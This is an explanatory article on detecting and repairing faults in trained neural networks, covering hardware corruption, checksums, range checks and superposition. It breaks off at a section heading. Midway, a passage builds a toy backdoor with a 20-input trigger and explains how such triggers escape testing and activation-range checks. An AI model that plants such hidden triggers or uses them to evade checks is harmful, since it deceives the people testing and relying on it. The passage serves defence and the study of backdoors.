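# Repairing faulty parts of a trained neural network without retraining

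## What counts as a fault, a part and a repair in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a training program fits to examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, classify particle collisions and write text. When one goes wrong in use, the standard remedy is to train it again. Technicians who maintain aircraft or telephone exchanges instead find the failed part, isolate it, and switch to a spare or fit a patch, without rebuilding the whole machine. How far this practice applies to a trained network depends on how one defines a part, a fault and a repair, all of which are less obvious in a network than in a gearbox.

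*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) gives three reasons for wanting an alternative to retraining. Retraining can be very expensive. It requires the original training data, which an owner who got the network from someone else may not have. It also doesn't guarantee that the known mistakes will be fixed or that no new ones will appear.

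### What a network consists of

The network's adjustable constants are its *weights*. A *neuron* takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. A common choice of function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are grouped into *layers*, and each layer takes the activations of the one before as its inputs. Running an input through all the layers is a *forward pass*, which computes new activations each time but doesn't change the weights.

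Training changes the weights by *gradient descent*. The training program makes a forward pass on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the *loss*), and computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then shifts the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with other examples. No one assigns a job to a particular neuron, which makes a faulty neuron harder to find later.

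Most language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; every layer reads from it and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token's representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, and the others consist of *attention heads*, each of which copies information from one token's stream into another's.

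Elhage and colleagues also show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs are added together. Removing a head therefore deletes one term from a sum, which is about as close as a transformer gets to having a removable part. Later layers still take that sum as input, though, and there is no guarantee that they will work properly without the missing term.

Some large models replace a block of neurons with several blocks, called *experts*, and add a small *router* that picks a few experts for each token. The *part* on which a repair acts can be a weight, a neuron, a head, a layer or an expert. It can also be a *direction in activation space*, a fixed pattern across the activations of many neurons, because networks often store a feature in such a pattern. They often fit more patterns into a layer than it has dimensions by letting the patterns overlap, which is called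 *superposition*.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Three neurons are enough for a network that computes exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 + h2 − 2h3.

Together, the neurons h1 and h2 count the ones in the input. The neuron h3 becomes active only when both inputs are 1, and its output weight of −2 then cancels the count.

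| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | y when h3 is dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the last column, h3 is dead, meaning it outputs 0 for every input. The output at (1,1) is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 instead of 0. The other three rows do not change, because h3 was already 0 there.

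### Fault, error, failure

Fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering that keeps computers working when something in them breaks, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

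In the small network, the dead neuron is the fault. The error is the value 0 at h3 when both inputs are 1, and the failure is the answer 2. For the other three inputs the fault is dormant, in the engineers' term: it is there, but it produces no error. A test that happened to leave out (1,1) would pass the broken network with full marks. An error can also fade before it reaches the output, if later steps never use the wrong value or overwrite it. (People who work on AI usually say "error" for a wrong answer. In this vocabulary a wrong answer is a failure.)

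The definition includes the words "adjudged or hypothesized" because one can always ask what caused a cause. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell (2001) explain in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that the concept of a fault is used to stop this regress, at a point that depends on who is asking. A data engineer may trace a misread photograph to the people who labelled the training set, but someone who has to repair the network without retraining it must stop at the weights, the hardware that stores them and the connections on either side.

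The same 2001 work describes how a fault-tolerant machine responds to an error. The system detects the error and removes it, for instance by rolling back to a saved state. It then handles the underlying fault in three steps: diagnosis identifies the fault's location and type, isolation takes the faulty component out of service, and reconfiguration switches in a spare or shares the work among the remaining components. For a neural network, the process has four stages: detect, isolate, recover and verify. The search for the responsible part (*localisation*) is the first half of isolation.

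Verification is easy to forget and, for networks, perhaps the hardest of the four. Avižienis and colleagues ask for new checks after every correction, to make sure it had no undesired consequences. In a network, such a consequence, called a *side effect*, can appear anywhere, because changing a single weight can alter the output globally, as Fu and Li note. A small edit to the weights can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) illustrates the effort involved. The researchers took a network trained on a company's images of cars and applied a repair tool that changes only a small number of weights. They ran the tool ten times under each of 66 settings and found a pattern that repaired the model without breaking any case it had previously got right. By their account, earlier studies had reduced such losses,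 but none had reported avoiding them completely.

### Damage, interface faults and learned defects

Faults in networks come from three places, and the difference decides what a repair can aim at.

*Damage* is a change, after training, to the weights or the hardware that holds them. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged five small language models. In their main experiment, they changed 64 columns of one weight matrix in each of two layers. Each damaged matrix was therefore the original plus a known change, W_damaged = W_original + D. Subtracting D restores the original, so an exact repair exists even if whoever does the repair doesn't know D.

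An *interface fault* leaves the learned solution intact but creates a mismatch between the network and the software around it. For example, a vision network may receive images with their colour channels in reverse order. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collects a range of such faults, which arise when somebody moves a model from one system to another. A converter may store a weight tensor with its axes in the wrong order, or the program that reads the outputs may expect a box's coordinates in a different order from the one the network uses. These faults are silent because the model still runs and returns plausible outputs.

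A *learned defect* is one that training put into the weights. Fu and Li give the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which may in some situations advise a turn towards the oncoming plane. There was never a version of that network without the defect, so no file holds one. A backdoor that an attacker planted during training is also a learned defect, because training produced it, even though the attacker intended it. *PRUNE* (2025), a work on making networks forget selected data, lists attacks during training among the reasons for repair.

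In notation from Li and colleagues, f(z; θ) is the released network, with input z and weights θ. The faulty installation computes f(τ(z); φ(θ)), where τ is any change to the input before it reaches the network and φ is any change to the stored weights. (Putting the outputs in the wrong order is equivalent to shuffling rows in the last layer, so it falls under φ.) A perfect repair is an edit Δ to the stored weights such that f(τ(z); φ(θ) + Δ) = f(z; θ) on the inputs the network receives in use. Repairing damage and interface faults means restoring f(z; θ), but when the defect was learned, τ and φ change nothing and f(z; θ) is itself wrong.

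Avižienis and colleagues explain that testers looking for physical faults in hardware can compare the unit with a reference system known to be good, the "golden unit". For faults that arose in development, the reference is generally the specification, which can itself contain faults. A network with a learned defect has no golden unit, so someone has to specify the right behaviour. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) deals with such a defect in a pretrained classifier of jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collider. A single neutral particle of very low energy could change the classification. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a rule from physics, not from the network, as the specification: the repaired model should treat each jet as the original model treats the same jet without its very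 low-energy neutral particles.

Li and colleagues score a repair by the share of lost performance it recovers, (s_edit − s_def) / (s_ref − s_def), where s_def is the score of the faulty model, s_edit is the score after the repair and s_ref is the score of the fault-free model. They count a model as repaired if this share is 0.8 or above. This measure can't be calculated for a learned defect, because s_ref is not available.

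Even when a faulty part has a correct state, the repairer may not be able to restore it. Some interface faults are simple to reverse once identified. For example, flipping a flipped convolution kernel (a small grid of weights that slides across the image) a second time corrects it. If the conversion has shuffled the 256 input channels of a layer, a correct order exists, but the repairer has to estimate it. If a normalisation layer has lost the running averages it uses to rescale activations, only the original file can restore the exact numbers, because new averages computed on the images at hand describe different data.

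A repair can restore a network's behaviour without restoring its original weights. Bolla and colleagues illustrate this with a column of two weights, (1, 2), which damage changes to (4, 2) by adding (3, 0). A repairer who notices that something is wrong in the horizontal direction may set that whole component to zero, leaving (0, 2). This removes the disturbance, and the outputs may well be fine, but it also removes the original weight of 1.

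### Three remedies, and the limits of "without retraining"

*Pruning* permanently removes weights or larger units. Engineers mostly do it to make models smaller and cheaper to run, but it can also isolate a fault. *Sparing* keeps a redundant part that takes over when another fails. *Weight patching* changes selected weights to correct a behaviour, using a formula, a solver or a search to determine the new values. Fu and Li use a closely related method that leaves the old weights unchanged and uses linear programming to compute a small extra network, which adds a correction to the output.

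Researchers disagree on how broadly to define "repair". *PRUNE* counts retraining and fine-tuning (a short further round of training) as repair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) separates data-driven repair, which retrains on an enlarged data set, from model-internal repair, which alters a subset of the weights, usually after locating the fault. Some methods in the second group find the neurons behind a biased decision and then retrain only those neurons. These methods do not count as repair without retraining, and neither does any other method that runs gradient descent on the network's own weights, however few.

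Li and colleagues give a useful strict definition of repair without retraining in their rules for a language-model agent that repairs vision networks. The agent could read all the weights freely and make 50 calls for forward passes, each on a limited batch of images. It could use closed-form calculations and combinatorial solvers. It could not use gradients, fit weights to labels by repeated optimisation, or look at a clean copy of the model. Clean copies were banned to make the experiment a test. In practice, copying back the stored weights is the most obvious repair, and it involves no training. Switching to another part while the network runs also clearly counts. Search is more debatable, because a program that tries many values for a few weights and keeps the best is optimising something. It counts as repair without retraining as long as it works on selected weights and judges its candidates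 by forward passes alone, which is a looser rule than the one in the experiment.

Repair is distinguished from retraining by its method, though the two can sometimes produce the same result. One of the scripts that Li and colleagues used for comparison refits a network's last layer by ridge regression, a formula that gives the best-fitting weights in one step, with a penalty on large ones. Gradient descent on the same objective would gradually approach the same weights. In other cases, the two methods produce very different weights. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) compares gradient fitting with a language-model agent that writes its own weight edits, using models that take both images and text and have had faults planted in them. When the damaged weights had been rounded, gradient fitting recovered more accuracy than an agent given a hint, but it changed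 nearly every weight it was allowed to change and restored almost none of them to their original values.

Some methods fall between the clear cases. Some of these use a gradient to find or compute an edit but never train the network with it. MEND, an editing method for language models, learns beforehand how to turn a gradient into a local change of weights, as Bolla and colleagues summarise it. Even Fu and Li's patch needs gradients, taken with respect to the input and not the weights, to trace the edges of the region where the correction should apply. Other methods train a small module added to the network. The best-known example is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a compact correction to a weight matrix. LoRA is training by any reasonable definition, but it leaves the original weights unchanged, so an engineer who dislikes the result can remove the module.

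## Detecting that a deployed network has gone wrong

How hard a fault is to detect depends mostly on whether there is a *reference*, a record of what is normal for the network. For damage and interface faults, the reference can be the released file or the network's outputs from before the change. A learned defect has no reference, so the operator has to rely on testing, which is much weaker.

### Stored copies and recorded outputs

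The reference that takes the least computation is a hash, a short number computed from every bit of the stored weights. If any bit changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. An operator who kept the original hash can recompute it from the weights in the processor's memory and compare the two. Hashing the file on disk instead would miss a bit that flipped after loading. A hash also can't show whether a conversion was correct, because rounding the weights or reordering them for a new chip changes the hash either way.

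Recorded outputs can reveal faults that leave the weights intact. The operator keeps some test inputs along with the released network's outputs, and later runs the inputs through the whole installation, including the software that prepares them. If that software has started to reverse the colour channels, for example, the outputs will usually differ from the recorded ones. Data centres test hardware similarly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud provider that puts machines through a small training run and compares the results with precomputed values. The running averages in a batch-normalisation layer also provide a small built-in reference for comparison.

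The comparison is exact only if a healthy system produces the same bits every time, and many don't. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and the software on a GPU (the type of processor that runs most large networks) often lets that order vary. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) measured this at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Moving a training job from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did. The engineers then fixed the order of operations everywhere, which changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Operators who don't do this have to allow some tolerance in the comparison, so they can miss small faults.

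### Hardware that miscalculates without an alarm

A hash of the weights can't detect a processor that multiplies intact weights incorrectly. Engineers call it *silent data corruption* when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta (2025) estimates about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of random bit flips, but doesn't state a time period for either figure.

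ByteDance has published a more precise count. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Ma and colleagues cite a Google estimate of one event every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. These counts come from training clusters, but finished networks run on similar chips, and Meta warns that corrupted results from a deployed network can reach thousands of users.

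Testing idle machines misses many faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year later, as the chips aged. Many of the errors depend on the values being computed, and one GPU made errors only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. Even when the engineers replayed the exact workload that had raised the alarm, the share of replays with an error ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%, depending on the GPU. Passing a test can therefore be weak evidence that a GPU is sound. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it passed every offline test, but the corruption returned a month later.

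Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three trained language models and measured accuracy on 13 tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 on tasks where the model writes out an answer. Errors in early and middle layers did less harm than errors in the last three or four, because later layers partly correct what they receive. On long answers, a flipped weight did more harm than a flipped activation because the weight stays wrong for every token that follows. When the flip occurred while the model was reading the prompt, average accuracy on one programming test fell from 42.4% to 40.2% with a flipped activation and to 38.2% with a flipped weight.

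### Checksums for matrix products

One way to catch a wrong calculation is to do it twice. In tests on attention in *FT-Transformer* (2025), duplication added 62.5% to the running time, while a checksum added 10.5%. The checksum method goes back to Huang and Abraham's *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984). It suits neural networks because most of their work is multiplying matrices.

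A layer with weights A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and input x = (1, 1) produces the outputs 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, which add up to 10. The same total can be computed without the outputs. Adding the two rows of A gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by x gives 4 + 6 = 10. If a hardware error turns the 7 into a 9, the outputs add up to 12, which is 2 more than the total computed from the weights and input.

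A second sum, which weights each output by its row number, locates the error. The correct total is 1×3 + 2×7 = 17. Weighting the rows of A the same way and adding them gives (7, 10), and multiplying that by x also gives 17. With the faulty output, the total is 1×3 + 2×9 = 21, which is off by 4. An error of size d in row i shifts the plain sum by d and the weighted sum by i × d, so dividing the second shift by the first gives the row number, here 4/2 = 2. Subtracting the plain sum's error of 2 from that output restores the correct value, 7. The correction works only if a single output is wrong.

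Checksums can also detect a damaged weight, provided that the operator computed the row total (4, 6) before the damage. Suppose the weight 4 later changes to 6. The outputs are now 3 and 9, and their sum of 12 doesn't match the 10 from the stored checksum. If the operator instead recomputes the row total from the damaged matrix, the result is (4, 8), which also gives 12, so the check misses the error.

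Huang and Abraham checked products of two full matrices using both row and column sums. A single wrong entry in the product causes a mismatch in one row sum and one column sum, and the entry lies where that row and column cross. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes on the order of MKN operations and the check takes on the order of MK + KN, so the check adds proportionally less computation as the matrices grow.

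Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. The classical formula for it holds only if K × u is at most 0.01, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) reports that for K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but about 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. Because the formula doesn't hold for bfloat16, Khosla set the tolerance by experiment. He measured 80 million row sums on a healthy GPU and chose a threshold that should produce one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 76% of single flips in the exponent bits, which set a number's magnitude, short of the 90% target he had registered beforehand. It caught none of 600 flips in the three lowest bits, which changed a value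 by between 0.4% and 3%. The test used random matrices on one GPU, so the percentages may not carry over to a real model.

*ReaLM* (2025) describes variants that take less computation by reducing the whole check to one number. Khosla first tried one of these variants, but it missed every flip of a sign or mantissa bit in 1,800 samples. Checking row by row instead caught 155 of 200 single sign flips.

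Results on defective hardware are also discouraging. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tried checksums on 15 faulty machines and missed the corruption on 14 of them, even with 32-bit numbers, because the errors were smaller than the allowance for rounding. Three of the machines had made no errors in one of the training experiments, so a few of the misses may come from machines that were working correctly at the time.

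Lei and colleagues improved detection by computing the checksum from the 32-bit result in the GPU's matrix units, before it is rounded to bfloat16. This checksum detected errors about 10,000 times smaller than one computed from the rounded output. When the GPU is idle, AEGIS repeats only the suspicious calculations and compares the results bit for bit, so rounding alone can't produce a confirmed report. Checking only a sample of the multiplications kept the slowdown to 0.86%. AEGIS detected all eight machines already known to be faulty, while the vendor's diagnostic tests detected two. The comparison puts the vendor's tests at a disadvantage, because all eight machines had passed stress tests before they entered the cluster.

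AEGIS's approach to detection only partly transfers to a deployed network. Twelve of the 18 incidents were detected because training already performs some calculations twice, which gave AEGIS a second result with little extra computation. A deployed network makes only forward passes, which don't include these duplicate calculations.

### Range checks on activations

A simpler check tests only whether an output exceeds its largest possible value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of a weight row and an input is never larger than the product of their lengths. In the example, the second row (3, 4) has length 5 and the input has length √2, so the output can't exceed about 7.07. The check would accept the correct output of 7 and reject the faulty 9, but it would miss an error that changed the 7 to a 5.

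That example is a favorable one, because the bound is close to the true value only when the row and the input point in nearly the same direction. Even so, in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) found that the bound kept 99% of a checksum's detection ability when they injected faults into the outputs of layers in four language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The bound took less than 5% extra time, compared with 6–13% for the checksum. Neither method raised a false alarm in a fault-free run. Most injected faults didn't change the generated text. The most harmful were flips in exponent bits, which tend to make the value extremely large.

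The bound did much worse on the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where it had only 55% of the checksum's detection ability. A small numerical error in the router can send a token to the wrong expert. An operator of such a model would do better to use the lower-overhead bound for most layers and a checksum for the router.

Other range checks use observed values instead of a formula. Meta records the usual distribution of each neuron's outputs and looks for deviations, but calls the method resource-intensive and suggests applying it to a sample of the traffic. Small faults are hard to detect with any of these methods. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector during the training of two models of about a billion weights or fewer. With one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, the detector caught 41–43% of faults that touched 10 numbers and 78–86% of those that touched 100,000.

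More monitoring can also have drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues found that hashing results only where GPUs exchange data added 4.3% to the running time and let them identify the faulty GPU but not the faulty operation. Hashing after every operation added 684%. Heavy monitoring also made two of the defective GPUs fail less often, apparently because it changed the timing of their work.

### Learned defects and the limits of testing

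The checks described so far do not detect a defect that the network learned in training. The hash matches because the defect was already in the weights at release, and the checksum agrees because the hardware multiplies those weights correctly. The network's outputs also match the recorded ones, which contain the same defect. The remaining option is to compare the network's answers with answers known to be correct.

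Suppose a network gets 80% of 500 test inputs right. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves such a figure, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 77% or 83%. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 6,400 inputs with known correct answers. The same 500 inputs would reveal much more if the network could be compared with an intact copy. On a deterministic system, the two must give identical outputs, so a single difference proves that something has changed.

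Rare failures are a bigger problem than imprecise averages. If a failure occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of not seeing it in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A failure on one input in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For the defective GPU at ByteDance that failed least often, it would take 300 million replays. The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody recognises the failure when it happens.

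An attacker can make p as small as they like with a *backdoor*, a learned response to a hidden trigger. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. We can build a backdoor into the exclusive-or network by hand by adding 20 inputs t1 to t20, each 0 or 1, and a neuron h4 = ReLU(t1 + … + t20 − 19), so that the output becomes y = h1 + h2 − 2h3 + h4. The new neuron stays at 0 unless all 20 extra inputs are 1, in which case it adds 1 to the answer. Random inputs set it off about once in a million tries, so a tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Each input the attacker adds to the trigger doubles that number. Tests taken from ordinary use may never contain the trigger.

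In a network this small, anyone who reads the weights will find h4, and deleting it removes the backdoor. A range check would also detect the backdoor, at least during an attack, because h4 was 0 on every normal input. But a backdoor learned in training can be spread over many neurons that also process normal inputs, so every activation may stay within its usual range.

### A broken network or an unusual input

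Another weakness of range checks is that they react to anything unusual, including unusual input to a sound network. A vision network trained on daylight photographs will show odd activations at night even though the network hasn't changed. Lei and colleagues saw something similar in AEGIS, which also warns when a checksum difference is far larger than on comparable GPUs. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs that proved faulty and six from one suspicious GPU whose fault the offline tests couldn't reproduce. Three came from different GPUs while a model was still warming up, when extreme values are normal.

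Rerunning the same input on an installation known to be good, and comparing the results with the stored references, distinguishes between most of the possible explanations.

| What is wrong | Hash of the weights in memory | Recorded test inputs | Same input on a good installation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damaged weights | differs | differ if they use the damaged part | output changes |
| Faulty processor | matches | may differ, often only occasionally | output changes |
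| Interface fault | matches, unless a converter changed the weights | usually differ | output changes |
| Learned defect | matches | match | same output |
| Sound network, unusual input | matches | match | same output |

A mismatch can come from a software bug as well as from bad hardware. One of the alarms at ByteDance came from a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

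The last two rows of the table are identical, so these checks can't tell a learned defect from an unusual input. Activation records help a little, since a wrong answer with ordinary activations points towards a learned defect. But if the daylight network misreads a photograph taken at night, we need a specification to decide whether that is a defect, because it depends on whether the network was required to work at night.

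## Why trained networks do not divide into separate parts

An operator who knows that a network is faulty still has to find out whether the fault lies in a part they can remove or replace. A part is *separable* if changing it alters one function of the network and leaves the others unchanged. A function here is something the network does on some set of inputs, such as adding two numbers or closing a bracket. The definition needs a tolerance for small changes, because changing almost any weight shifts many outputs slightly.

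If we count each row of the exclusive-or table as a function, h3 is the only separable neuron in that network, because deleting it spoils only the answer for (1,1). Deleting h1 changes the answer for (1,0) from 1 to 0 and the answer for (1,1) from 0 to −1, and deleting h2 makes the same changes to the answers for (0,1) and (1,1). Removing a neuron therefore can't change only the answer for (1,0).

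### Nearly decomposable systems

Some complex systems do divide into parts that can be treated almost separately. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside each one. His example is a building with good insulation between its rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles within a room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the whole building in days. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their overall temperatures. A builder could move a partition inside one room and predict the result without a plan of the other rooms.

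Simon thought such systems were common in nature, although they are extremely rare among all conceivable systems. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. Each time Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and then joins the groups, so he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. He argued that evolution favours hierarchies because they are the complex forms that have time to arise.

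Gradient descent starts with a complete network of random weights and adjusts them all together, so it never depends on a half-finished part staying in one piece, as Simon's interrupted watchmaker does. Simon's reason for expecting modules therefore doesn't carry over to trained networks, although there may be other reasons to expect them.

A later commentary, *Simon on complexity* (2013), objects that nonlinearity makes it doubtful whether anyone can separate the influences of connected subsystems. The objection matters for neural networks because two parts can be independent when the network processes one sentence and closely linked when it processes another. For example, small changes upstream of a ReLU neuron have no effect beyond it while it is well below its threshold, but they do once it is active.

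### The argument against replaceable parts

Replacing part of a network can change one function alone only if that function has its own separate set of weights. There is generally no reason for training to separate functions this way, so a local change to the weights will usually have side effects.

Someone with a stored copy of a network can restore a damaged weight without knowing which functions use it, because the original value is right for all of them. The lack of separate parts is therefore a problem only for repairing learned defects and damage for which no copy survives. Even then, a repair can sometimes be limited to certain inputs instead of certain weights. Fu and Li's patch, for example, takes effect only within a chosen region of inputs.

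Unless the training objective rewards boundaries between parts, as some methods described later do, the loss depends only on the network's outputs. A network divided into separate parts then has the same loss as an undivided one with the same outputs, so the loss doesn't favour the divided network. Other features of training or of the architecture might still produce boundaries.

### Units without a fixed identity

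Many different sets of weights compute the same function. We can swap h1 and h3 in the exclusive-or network, along with their input and output weights, without changing any of its answers. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, so three neurons have six. We can also rescale neurons in a ReLU network. If we replace h3 with ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10), its activation becomes ten times larger, and changing its output weight from −2 to −0.2 cancels the difference.

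Where no activation function intervenes, the weights can be changed even more freely without affecting the model's behavior. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can multiply a model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) by an invertible matrix M and apply M⁻¹ to the weights that follow. The resulting model behaves identically, but its individual dimensions have completely different meanings.

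Because of these symmetries, a unit can be identified only by the weights around it. Neuron 17 in one network generally doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in a network trained from a different random start, so a repairer can't simply use one to replace the other. Researchers do find similar neurons in different networks, such as detectors for curves, but they have to search for them. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its importance, since rescaling can change it without changing what the network computes. A repairer can still take units from a copy of the same network, because every unit in it is in its original place.

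ReLU limits the freedom to rotate a layer, because it acts on each neuron separately and a general rotation would change the outputs. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes of such a layer a *privileged basis* and argue that it encourages features to line up with single neurons. This is one reason boundaries might form between parts of the network.

### Neurons with several jobs

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Deleting such a neuron to correct how a model handles dates would also affect how it handles the other three. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons corresponding to a single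 clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

Sometimes the only problem is that the neuron is the wrong part to choose. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores feature A in the direction (1, 1)/√2 and feature B in the direction (1, −1)/√2. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations with its direction. Both neurons respond to both features, and deleting either neuron halves both readouts. But the two directions are at right angles, so removing direction A deletes feature A and leaves B unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by whether the feature directions overlap, since neurons can be polysemantic (respond to several features) without any overlap. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a mathematical result that random starting weights can lead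 to polysemantic neurons even when a layer has more neurons than features.

Superposition is harder to deal with, because no choice of axes removes the overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features of varying importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Overlap does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

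Elhage and colleagues also found triangles, which are simple enough to work out by hand. Three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the activations are w2. Their dot product with w2 is 1, and their dot products with w1 and w3 are −0.5. These two unwanted values are *interference*. A ReLU sets them to zero, so the network's output is still correct.

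Suppose the first feature causes a failure and a repairer projects it out by removing the part of the activations that lies along w1. This sets the first coordinate to zero. Feature 2 becomes (0, √3/2), and its readout falls from 1 to 0.75. Its interference with feature 3 grows from −0.5 to −0.75. The table shows the three readouts after the ReLU.

| Features present | Readouts before the cut | Readouts after the cut |
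| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The cut removes feature 1, as intended, and weakens the other two. When features 2 and 3 are both present, as in the last row, they disappear because they now point in exactly opposite directions and cancel. Multiplying the remaining coordinate by 4/3 would bring the readout of either feature alone back to 1, but it can't undo the cancellation.

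How much this matters depends on how often the two features appear together. Shi and colleagues compare ways of recovering two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout misses half the variance of each. If each feature independently appears on one input in a thousand, both appear together on one in a million, about as rarely as random inputs trigger the hand-built backdoor. The side effect is then tiny on average and very hard to find.

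In this small example, the first feature can be removed more cleanly by setting the weights that write w1 to zero. The activations are the sum f1w1 + f2w2 + f3w3, where f1, f2 and f3 are the strengths of the features, so this leaves the other features unchanged. It works because each feature arrives on its own input. In a deep network, the inputs are mixtures of overlapping features from the layer before, so a weight that should pick up one feature will usually pick up a little of the others too. It is uncertain how far this applies to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models.

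### Searching for better parts

A network may still have separable parts, even if neurons are often the wrong ones. Some neurons do specialise. The 2024 survey describes experiments on language models in which early layers stored many features in superposition, while middle layers had neurons dedicated to single high-level features. In one- and two-layer toy models, the features that lowered the loss most each got their own dimension, while less important features shared dimensions. Training can therefore produce boundaries, at least around the features that matter most to the loss. But a neuron that responds to one feature is only a candidate for repair. To show that it is separable, researchers have to delete it and check whether the rest of the network's behaviour changes.

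Attention heads can specialise too, but a single function is sometimes spread across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer language model and found a head that, on average, gave most of its attention to the previous token. Several other heads did part of the same job. The researchers then divided the weights differently and found a piece, spread across the heads of one layer, whose removal sharply reduced the attention to recent tokens. Removing most of the other pieces they tested changed the average attention very little.

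#### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

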